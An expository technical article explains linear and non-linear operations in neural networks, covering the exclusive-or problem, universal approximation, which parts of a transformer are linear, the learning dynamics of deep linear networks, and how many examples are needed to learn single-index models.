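# Linear and non-linear operations in neural networks: data needs, predictability, expressive power and explanation

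## What linear and non-linear operations are, and the exclusive-or problem

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples and changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. Nearly all networks, from small image classifiers to the language models behind chatbots, alternate two kinds of operation. Linear operations multiply their inputs by constants and add up the results. Non-linear operations are all other operations, such as setting negative values to zero, rescaling, selecting, or multiplying one signal by another.

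According to the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, linear models are quick and reliable to fit but cannot capture an interaction between two inputs. Non-linear networks can, but training them is not guaranteed to find the best solution. People often go further and describe linear operations as simple, predictable and needing little data, and non-linear ones as powerful but unpredictable. Whether that is right depends largely on what "linear" and "unpredictable" mean, and people use each word in several ways. Most of these uses can be distinguished with a very small problem, exclusive-or.

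### Definitions

An operation f is linear if it obeys two rules for all inputs x and y and every number c:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)  and  f(cx) = c f(x)

The function f(x) = 3x is linear. For example, f(2) + f(5) = 6 + 15 = 21, which equals f(7). When the input and output are lists of numbers (vectors), a linear operation multiplies the input by a matrix W, a table of constants, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers.

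Adding a constant to a linear operation makes it affine. With g(x) = 3x + 1, g(2) + g(5) = 7 + 16 = 23, but g(7) = 22, so the addition rule fails. In a neural network, this constant is called the bias. Practitioners often loosely call affine operations linear too, which matters little because the bias can be treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

All other operations are non-linear. The most common example in networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is non-linear because ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) = 2 + 0 = 2, but ReLU(2 − 3) = ReLU(−1) = 0. ReLU is an activation function, the non-linear function that a network applies to a weighted sum. The sum and its activation function together form a unit, and units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Some networks also use layers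 that multiply two signals, which is non-linear as well. The inputs 2 and 3 give 6, but doubling both gives 24, whereas a linear operation would give 12.

### Stacked linear layers collapse into one

Suppose one layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the next applies W₂ and b₂ to the result, with no activation function in between. Multiplying out gives

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single affine layer with matrix W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. For example, if h = 2x + 1, then 3h − 4 = 6x − 1. The same step can be repeated for more layers, so a hundred linear layers can represent only what one layer can. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, checked the identity on random data, and the two versions differed by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

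In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers can compute only the functions that a single linear layer can, although a deep stack can still learn differently. Computer arithmetic can break this equivalence if it is coarse enough. According to *Computational Foundations*, the non-linearity in a method called EGGROLL comes from the number format, because eight-bit integers have a largest and a smallest value, and sums beyond them are clipped to the nearest limit.

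### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function, XOR for short, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any affine function of two inputs has the form f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Its values at (0,0) and (1,1) are b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Its values at (0,1) and (1,0) are w₂ + b and w₁ + b. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

Any affine function f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but XOR requires the left side to be 0 and the right side to be 2. No choice of weights can satisfy both, and stacking linear layers does not help because the stack is equivalent to a single linear layer. *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the affine function with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 for all four inputs. Applying a threshold, so that a positive f counts as 1 and anything else as 0, also fails, because the left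 side would have to be at most zero and the right side above zero, yet the two are equal. Hanada (2026) explains the problem geometrically in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. A straight line can separate the inputs for AND or for OR, but no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other.

Two ReLU units solve it:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First unit | Second unit | Output |
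|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 |
| (0,1) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| (1,0) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| (1,1) | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

The solution comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, which also explains why it works. Before the ReLU step, the two hidden values (h₁, h₂) are (0, −1) for the input (0,0), (1, 0) for both mixed inputs, and (2, 1) for the input (1,1). These points lie on a straight line, and along that line the output must rise from 0 to 1 and return to 0, which no affine function can do. ReLU changes the −1 to 0 and leaves the other values unchanged. The points then no longer share a line, and the weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂ gives the right answer for all four inputs. Without ReLU, the sum would be 2 for (0,0), 1 for both mixed inputs and 0 for (1,1).

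A linear model can also solve XOR if it receives the product x₁x₂ as a third input. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is linear in the three inputs and equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four cases. Ordinary linear regression can find these weights. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) uses the same product as a standard example of a feature, a quantity computed from the input for later steps to use. XOR therefore needs a non-linear operation, but that operation can be outside the part that learns.

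However, someone has to think of the feature. Grosse notes in *Multilayer Perceptrons* that fixed features take work to engineer and that there can be very many of them. His running example is a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, which gives 784 inputs, 306,936 pairwise products and about 80 million products of three. A network with hidden units instead learns its features from the data, and needs only one per hidden unit.

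Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a single unit with a hard threshold, in 1958. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR, and Ting counts their critique, along with the weak computers of the time, among the causes of a long decline in neural network research. Two layers of threshold units can compute XOR. One hidden unit detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "not both are 1", and the output unit requires both. According to the course chapter *Breaking Through*, the difficulty in 1969 was that people could set such weights by hand but had no broadly effective way to learn them from examples. Backpropagation, which computes how the error changes with each weight in every layer, appeared in Paul Werbos's thesis in 1974 and became widely known in 1986. It also required a different activation function, because a hard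 threshold is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope does not show which way to change a weight.

Real data resembles XOR less often than the problem's fame suggests, at least among the small datasets people use to try out new methods. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra (2026), in *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, compared classifiers on eight such datasets, taking the best of 25 training runs each time. On Iris, a set of flower measurements, a linear classifier reached 98% and a conventional network 100%. On a set of rice grains the scores were 93% and 94%, and on two concentric circles of points they were 61% and 99%. The comparison was aimed at research on resistor circuits that learn. Such circuits are linear, so the collapse applies to them, but one had seemed to learn the Iris task. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra traced its success to the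 final step, in which an ordinary computer assigned each output to the class with the nearest average. That step scored 97% when applied to the raw measurements without a circuit. A high score from an elaborate model therefore means little without a simple baseline on the same data.

### Universal approximation and what it leaves out

With enough hidden units, ReLU networks can do far more than XOR. The universal approximation theorem makes this precise. Take an activation function σ that is continuous and not a polynomial, a continuous function g on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there are a number N and weights aᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ such that

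|g(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε, with the sum running from i = 1 to N,

for every x in the set. In other words, one hidden layer is enough to come as close as one likes. For ReLU and a single input the idea is easy to picture: each unit adds one bend to a graph made of straight pieces, and a graph with enough bends can follow any continuous curve.

A network with one hidden layer needs a non-linear activation function to be a universal approximator, but a polynomial one is not enough. If σ(z) = z², any weighted sum of units is a polynomial of degree at most two, however many units there are, so the layer cannot approximate a sine wave over several periods. One of these non-linear units can still solve XOR, since (x₁ − x₂)² equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

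The theorem gives no size for the network. Grosse's demonstration, for inputs of −1 or 1, uses one hidden unit for each possible input, which means 2ᴰ units for D inputs and over a million for D = 20. Many functions need far fewer, including parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, parity depends only on their sum s, so one hidden layer of D ReLU units can compute it for D inputs. XOR is parity for two inputs, and its solution extends to three inputs as ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2). Grosse gives parity as a function that requires an exponentially large network with one hidden layer, but that is true of two-layer circuits of AND and OR gates, not of ReLU networks.

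Depth does save units for some other functions. The function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½), which has the same hump shape as the XOR solution, rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 ReLU units and produces a sawtooth of 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce the same curve, because each ReLU unit adds at most one bend.

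Nor does the theorem guarantee that training finds the right weights. Birchfield's notes contain a small experiment that separates the two questions. The task was to tell points in a disk from points in a ring around it. An exhaustive search over straight cuts got 74% right at best. Birchfield then trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, from five random starting points at each width:

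| Hidden units | Accuracy, worst to best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.8% to 73.3% | 72.0% |
| Two | 67.5% to 95.8% | 89.5% |
| Three | 72.5% to 100% | 89.5% |
| Four | 100% in every run | 100% |

A network with one hidden unit can make only one straight cut, so no amount of training could have lifted it past the limit for straight cuts. All five runs with two units failed. That does not prove that no solution exists, but geometry suggests it, because closing off a region of the plane takes at least three straight cuts. With three units a perfect solution exists, since one run found it, but the other runs missed it. Networks with four units were reliable when their weights started at random values. When all the weights started at zero, the same four-unit network stayed at 50%, because every unit received the same updates and none could specialize.

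The theorem does not address whether a network will generalize from its training data. As Grosse remarks, a network large enough to represent anything is also large enough to memorize its training examples, and memorizing them does not show that it will answer a new one correctly. The theorem also covers only a bounded set of inputs and does not constrain the network outside it.

### Which parts of a transformer are linear

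Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, according to the textbook chapter *Transformers*. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which applies a linear map, an activation function and a second linear map to each position separately. Normalization steps keep the vectors at a steady scale.

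In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote these parts to make their linear structure easy to see. Each layer reads from a running vector at each position and adds its result back to that vector. This addition is the residual connection. Within an attention layer, several heads work in parallel, and each head takes three steps. It multiplies every position's vector xⱼ by a matrix to get a value vector, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. It then mixes the values from different positions, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the attention weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i takes from position j. Finally, it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix W_O. If the attention weights are held fixed, all three steps are linear, so the whole head is linear.

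However, the head computes the attention weights from the same vectors, so the weights are not fixed. It multiplies each vector by two further matrices to get a query and a key, and scores each pair of positions by the product of one position's query and the other's key. Doubling all the vectors therefore quadruples the scores. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling those scores to 4 and 0 changes the weights to about 0.98 and 0.02. Linear attention drops the softmax but keeps the products, so it is still not linear in its input, despite its name.

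Normalization is also non-linear. The standard version subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, which is a linear step, and then divides by their standard deviation, which is a non-linear one. The vectors (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1), so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, whereas a linear operation would double it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold all of normalization except this input-dependent scaling into the neighbouring matrices.

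The table lists each part and its number of parameters, leaving out biases, for vectors of length d and a vocabulary of V tokens. The sizes of the block's matrices follow the count in *transformer param count*, assuming the heads have a combined size of d.

| Part | Linear in its input? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (a matrix with one vector per token) | Yes | Vd |
| Query, key and value projections | Yes | 3d² per block |
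| Products of queries and keys | No | None |
| Softmax | No | None |
| Mixing of values | Yes, for fixed attention weights | None |
| Attention output projection | Yes | d² per block |
| Residual addition | Yes | None |
| The two matrices of the MLP layer | Yes | 8d² per block |
| Activation function | No | None |
| Two normalization steps | No | 4d per block |
| Output matrix (from vectors to token scores) | Yes | Vd |

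The matrices in a block hold 12d² parameters. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768, so the matrices in each block hold about 7.1 million parameters. Normalization has 3,072 per block, about 0.04% as many. Almost all of a transformer's learned parameters are therefore in linear maps. Softmax and the activation functions have no parameters, but they can make the model's behaviour far from linear because they determine, for each input, which of the learned maps take effect and how strongly.

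Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with every block removed. Its embedding and output matrices multiply into one matrix, and it can predict the next token only from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". They could explain small transformers with only attention layers in detail, since fixing the attention weights makes everything else in them linear, but they had much less success with MLP layers, which are non-linear.

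### Four meanings of "linear"

A function is linear in its input, as defined above, if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor and the effects of separate changes to the input add up.

A model can instead be linear in its parameters. The function θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₁x₂ is not linear in x₁ and x₂ together, but for a given input it is linear in the weights θ. This makes the model easy to fit because, as Hanada shows, its squared error normally has a single lowest point, which a formula gives directly. The features can be as complicated as one likes; one of Hanada's examples has a hyperbolic cosine of a sine. A model can also be linear in its input but not in its parameters. For example, two stacked linear layers with one weight each compute w₂w₁x, which contains a product of parameters.

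Networks can also be linear near or at one input. The ReLU solution to XOR equals x₁ + x₂ where that sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ where it is above 1, so it is exactly affine around almost any point. Smooth functions are approximately affine close to a point. Being linear "at" an input is an even weaker property. Freezing the non-linear parts at the values they take on that input leaves a linear map that gives the right output there. For x² at x = 3, freezing one of the two factors gives the map 3x, while the tangent line is 6x − 9. Both equal 9 at x = 3, but only the tangent line has the right slope.

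The last meaning concerns how a network stores concepts in its activations, the values of its units as it processes an input. A concept is stored linearly if it can be read from a weighted sum of the activations. In the XOR network, the weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂ of the hidden units gives the answer, although no weighted sum of the original inputs does. Researchers who speak of linear representations in language models usually mean this, and the network may still compute those activations in a very non-linear way.

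### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output even when a function is linear. If a function adds up 10,000 inputs with a weight of 1 each, raising every input by 0.01 raises the output by 100. But in a linear function, the same change to the input has the same effect everywhere, and one can read that effect from the weights. By contrast, in the ReLU network for XOR, a slight increase in x₁ raises the output near (0.2, 0.2) and lowers it near (0.8, 0.8).

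A model may also be unreliable away from its training data. The three formulas given so far for XOR, which are the ReLU network, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and (x₁ − x₂)², are all correct on the four inputs that define the task. But at (0.5, 0.5) they give 1, 0.5 and 0, and at (2, 2) they give −2, −4 and 0. The training data don't determine which of them is right at those points. An affine model has less freedom to vary away from the data, because the values at three points that do not lie on one line fix an affine function of two inputs. However, it still extends the same plane into regions where the plane is wrong.

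The remaining sense is that one cannot deduce the behaviour of the whole from the parts taken singly. The equation that rules out affine solutions to XOR, rearranged, is a statement about combined effects:

f(1,1) − f(0,0) = [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]

For an affine function, the effect of switching on both inputs is the sum of the effects of switching on each alone. For XOR, switching on either input alone adds 1, so the sum is 2, but switching on both has an effect of 0. XOR is deterministic, so anyone who has the formula can compute all four outputs exactly. But an experimenter who had measured only the single switches and added their effects would predict the wrong output for switching on both.

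## Deep linear networks: a linear function that is learned non-linearly

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. It multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so it can represent only linear functions. Researchers study these networks for how they learn. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), their training can show features that are typical of non-linear networks but absent from one-layer linear models, and the training equations have exact solutions in several important cases.

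The smallest such network, w₂w₁x, has two layers with one weight each. Because the weights are multiplied, the effect of changing one depends on the other. For x = 1, raising w₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.001 if w₂ is 0.01, and by 0.2 if w₂ is 2. A network that starts with small weights therefore learns slowly at first and speeds up as its weights grow.

### How a mode grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked this out for two layers of any width in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated with one another and all have the same scale. The correlations between inputs and outputs then determine everything the network can learn. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs one input pattern with one output pattern and has a strength s.

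Suppose the correct outputs are y₁ = 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and y₂ = 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

y₁ + y₂ = 4(x₁ + x₂)  and  y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂

One mode links the sums and has strength 4. The other links the differences and has strength 1.

If the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes do not affect each other. Each behaves like a separate network with one weight per layer and the error ½(s − w₂w₁)². Training by gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, at a speed proportional to the slope:

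τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₂w₁)  and  τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₂w₁)

Here t is training time and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.001 makes τ equal to 1,000 training steps. Let a = w₂w₁ be the size that the mode has reached in the network. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is what the mode still has to learn. The factor a comes from the second layer, and it makes growth slow while a is small. Starting from a₀, the solution is

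a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The mode reaches half its final size at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, the mode with s = 4 reaches this point at (τ/8) ln 3999 ≈ 1.04τ, and the mode with s = 1 at (τ/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ. The table shows both modes of the example and their combined error over time.

| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
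| 0.5τ | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The error barely changes at first, drops steeply as the strong mode grows, levels off near 0.5 and then falls again. At 2τ the network computes roughly 2x₁ + 2x₂ for both outputs, so it has learned what they have in common but almost nothing about how they differ. The weight from x₂ to y₁ has risen to nearly 2 by then and later falls to 1.5, although each mode only grows.

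A smaller starting value a₀ lengthens the plateaus. With a₀ at one millionth, the half-way times increase to 1.90τ and 6.91τ. But the time to climb from 10% to 90% of the final size does not depend on a₀. It is (τ/2s) ln 81, which is 0.55τ for the strong mode and 2.20τ for the weak one. The drops look more abrupt because the plateaus before them are longer.

A single linear layer trained on the same data ends with the same function but learns it differently. Its modes follow τ da/dt = s − a, so both get half-way after about 0.69τ, with no plateau and no order. For k weight matrices with equal starting weights, the equation becomes

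τ da/dt = k a^(2 − 2/k) (s − a)

which gives the earlier equations for k = 1 and k = 2. Depth need not slow learning without limit. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. From aligned starting weights, the number of steps levelled off as depth increased. From ordinary random weights it kept growing.

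### What the solution assumes

The formula requires whitened inputs, aligned and equal starting weights, and very small training steps computed on the whole dataset. Random starting weights are not aligned, so the modes compete at first. To test how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on a dataset of 32 items with 1,000 features each. A branching tree generated the features so that related items had similar ones. Networks that started from small random weights followed the formula reasonably well.

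Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, explain why. They start the first layer at small random values and the second at zero. Early in training, the network's directions turn towards the modes while its output stays close to zero and the error hardly changes. The modes then grow, strongest first. Let ρ be the scale of the squared starting weights, and measure time in units of τ. When ρ is very small, by time c ln(1/ρ) the network has learned the modes with strength above 1/(2c), provided it has enough hidden units. The half-way formula gives the same rule for a very small start. So training can produce alignment by itself, at least in this setting. The inputs still have to be whitened, and the analysis covers how the network fits its training data, not how well it generalizes.

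The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. Muon, an optimizer used for some large language models, rescales each weight update so that all its directions have about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that a simplified version of Muon no longer learns the strongest modes first. In the two-mode example, both modes would grow at the same pace, and the weaker one would finish first because its final size is smaller.

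Most practical training also computes each step from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes this case as not yet understood for fully connected linear networks that learn in stages. It uses the predicted peak in the weights' random motion to tell when a four-layer network will learn each mode.

### Lazy and rich training

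The mode equation assumed that both layers start with equal weights. If they don't, the difference λ = w₂² − w₁² stays constant throughout training, because both squares change at the same rate. The mode then follows

τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a)

When λ = 0, this is the earlier equation. When |λ| is large, the square root stays close to |λ|, and the mode approaches s exponentially, as in a single layer.

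Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the corresponding equations for whole weight matrices, again with whitened inputs. Their solutions connect two regimes that researchers had also found in non-linear networks. In the rich regime, training reshapes the network's features, and the learning curves are S-shaped. In the lazy regime, the network behaves throughout training almost like a model that is linear in its parameters, and its features usually change very little.

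When λ = −100, w₁ starts near 10 and w₂ near zero. To learn a mode with s = 4, w₂ rises to 0.40 and w₁ only to 10.01. Modes of strength 4 and strength 1 are both half learned after about 0.007τ. The first layer's features barely change, and the second layer learns how to combine them.

With λ = +100 the learning curve is the same, but now the small first layer does the learning and takes on the structure of the task. To test transfer, Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then added a new feature and trained it on one item with the other weights fixed. They checked whether the networks extended the feature sensibly to related items. Networks with λ at zero or above did, but those with a large first layer did not. A fast exponential learning curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned no useful features.

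The balance between the layers also affects robustness to noise in the weights. All these networks end up computing the same function, so noise in the inputs harms them equally. Noise in the weights does more damage when the weights are large. The squares of the weights add up to √(λ² + 4s²), which for s = 4 is 8 when λ = 0 and about 100 when λ is 100 or −100.

Overall scale matters in non-linear networks too. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment in which a ReLU network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by a small constant (0.1), its weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three units. With a large constant (30), the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. A network trained in this second way is called lazy.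 It is nearly linear in its parameters but non-linear in its input, the reverse of a deep linear network. Simon and colleagues add that lazy models leave out feature learning, and so often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

A network can also change regime during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that adding random noise to the training labels can move a wide two-layer linear network from the lazy regime to the rich one, because the noise gradually shrinks the first-layer weights.

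### What carries over to non-linear networks

Non-linear networks also show plateaus, sudden drops in error and a tendency towards simple solutions early in training. In deep linear networks, these come from saddle points, settings of the weights where the slope is zero but the error can still fall in some direction. When w₁ and w₂ are both zero, changing either weight alone leaves the error unchanged, but raising both together reduces it. After the network learns its strongest mode, it stays for a while near another saddle point, where the remaining modes are still close to zero.

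Deep ReLU networks with small starting weights also begin near a saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that along the best route away from it, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, this direction is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so at least twice as large in the sixteenth layer. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives one account of learning in stages for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. In that paper, a solution is simple if a few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads can express it. For a linear network, this means using few modes.

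The formula's numerical accuracy is less general than the pattern. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also roughly described a network with the S-shaped activation function tanh on the same 32 items, but they warned that this probably depended on the problem. A tanh network with small weights starts out almost linear, because tanh(z) is almost equal to z when z is near zero. The researchers did not expect the formula to stay accurate once the weights had grown enough to push z out of that range.

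The choice of activation function can change what the network has learned by the end of training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied networks trained on objects with two properties, shape and colour. They compared the direction from circles to squares for red objects with the direction for blue objects. If the two are parallel, the network represents shape the same way for both colours. Their exact solution for a linear network predicts that, whatever the inputs, the directions end up perfectly parallel whenever the training targets contain shape and colour but not their exclusive-or.

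The prediction held approximately for an S-shaped activation function. For ReLU, under further symmetry assumptions, it held only if the inputs encoded shape at least as strongly as the exclusive-or of shape and colour. As the exclusive-or increasingly dominated the inputs, the two directions became opposite. In small image networks, smaller starting weights brought the directions closer to parallel at their peak alignment during training, as the linear theory had predicted.

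No deep linear network can show how a network learns exclusive-or itself, because none can represent it.

### Calculable but not simple

Without activation functions, training can be calculated, but it is still not simple. Suppose a two-layer network with one weight per layer has learned s = 4 with w₁ = w₂ = 2, and the correct answer then changes to −4. A single-layer model would move smoothly from 4 to −4. In the two-layer network, the weights stay equal, so their product cannot become negative, and training shrinks both towards zero, where they get stuck. Dominé and colleagues prove that such reversals succeed if λ is not zero. In simulations with λ = 0, rounding errors let the network escape after a very long delay.

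In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) derived the best weights for a linear network of any depth with one output, trained with weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights. Their solution is explicit except for a single number that has no general formula. With one hidden layer, training can settle at all-zero weights only if the penalty is so strong that zero is the best solution. With two or more hidden layers, zero is always a local minimum, even when a much better solution exists.

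Three weights of 0.01 each illustrate the reason. The network's gain from fitting the data is proportional to their product, 0.000001, while the penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares, 0.0003. Unless the penalty is extremely weak, training pulls the weights back to zero. Ziyin and colleagues observed a similar collapse in ResNet18, a non-linear image network, on a standard set of small photographs. Under strong weight decay, ResNet18 and a deep linear network of similar depth both fell to the performance of a trivial model. A one-layer linear model never fell that far.

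## Learning one hidden direction: how many examples are needed

To count the examples that a method needs, theorists use artificial tasks, because in real ones nobody knows the function that produced the labels. A standard choice is the single-index model:

y = g(w·x)

Here x is a list of d inputs, w is an unknown direction (a vector of length 1), and g is a function of one number. The label y depends on the input only through the weighted sum z = w·x. One can make g linear or non-linear without changing anything else, so the model is a good test of the claim that linear models need less data.

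Almost all known results assume Gaussian inputs, meaning each input is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The sum z then has a standard normal distribution too. A method's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Theory mostly describes how this number grows with d and ignores constant factors, so "about d² examples" means doubling d quadruples the number.

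### A linear target

Let g(z) = z, and add random noise with variance σ² to the labels. Least squares picks the d weights that give the smallest squared error on the n training examples. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives its average error on new inputs, beyond the noise that no method can predict. For Gaussian inputs it is

σ²d / (n − d − 1)

With 100 inputs and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

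| Training examples | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 111 | 10 |
| 201 | 1 |
| 1,101 | 0.1 |
| 10,101 | 0.01 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. A linear model trained on 201 examples does no better, and with 111 examples its error is ten times as large. Without noise, 100 examples determine the 100 weights exactly.

More elaborate methods cannot improve much on this. Mourtada proves that, whatever the distribution of the inputs, no method can guarantee an error below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every possible w. For 1,101 examples, that limit is 0.0998.

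### Fixed polynomial features

Now let g be a polynomial of degree q. As with XOR, one can compute products of the inputs in advance and fit a linear model to them. For d = 100, there are 100 features of degree one, 5,050 of degree two and 171,700 of degree three. With the constant, a cubic model has 176,851 coefficients, and least squares needs at least that many examples to determine them all, even without noise.

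Most of this effort is wasted. With two inputs,

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)³ = w₁³x₁³ + 3w₁²w₂x₁²x₂ + 3w₁w₂²x₁x₂² + w₂³x₂³

The four coefficients depend on only two numbers. With 100 inputs, 100 numbers determine all 171,700 coefficients of degree three. But the coefficients depend non-linearly on w, so a model that is linear in its parameters estimates each one separately, as if they were unrelated.

Kernel methods have the same problem. They predict by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, which amounts to a linear model on fixed features. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) reports that kernels treating all directions alike need about d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q. Networks in the lazy regime, whose features barely change during training, also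 need about this many.

### Searching for the direction

A network that learns its features can avoid needing so many examples. If training aligns a hidden unit's weights v with w, the unit's weighted sum becomes z, and the rest of the network only has to fit a curve in one variable. So there are only about d numbers to learn for the direction and a few more for the curve.

In principle, about d examples are enough. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that a brute-force search, which tries a fine grid of directions and keeps the one that fits best, can find w to within an error ε from about d/ε² examples. But the grid grows exponentially with d, so the search is infeasible for 100 inputs.

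For many functions, however, one can find the direction by multiplying each input vector by its label and averaging the results over the training set. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) shows that this average approaches w multiplied by the average slope of g. The average slope of ReLU is ½, so for y = ReLU(w·x) the average approaches ½w. Its relative squared error is about d/n, and the error of least squares on a linear target scales the same way. A non-linear g therefore does not by itself make the direction harder to find.

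The average fails for g(z) = z². The inputs x and −x then have the same label, so their contributions cancel.

### The information exponent

A quantity called the information exponent measures how far such cancellation goes. Its definition uses the Hermite polynomials, of which the first three are

He₁(z) = z,  He₂(z) = z² − 1,  He₃(z) = z³ − 3z

When z is standard normal, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, and any g with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The information exponent p is the lowest degree in that sum with a non-zero weight. For example, z³ equals He₃ + 3He₁ and has information exponent 1, while z³ − 3z equals He₃ and has exponent 3. Subtracting 3z removes the linear trend, which the simple average relies on.

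According to *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026), the information exponent is 1 for ReLU, 2 for |z| and z², and 4 for z² exp(−z²).

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) showed that this exponent, p, determines how many examples single-pass gradient descent needs. This method uses each example for only one training step. It needs about d examples when p = 1, d log d when p = 2 and d^(p−1) when p is 3 or more, ignoring further logarithmic factors.

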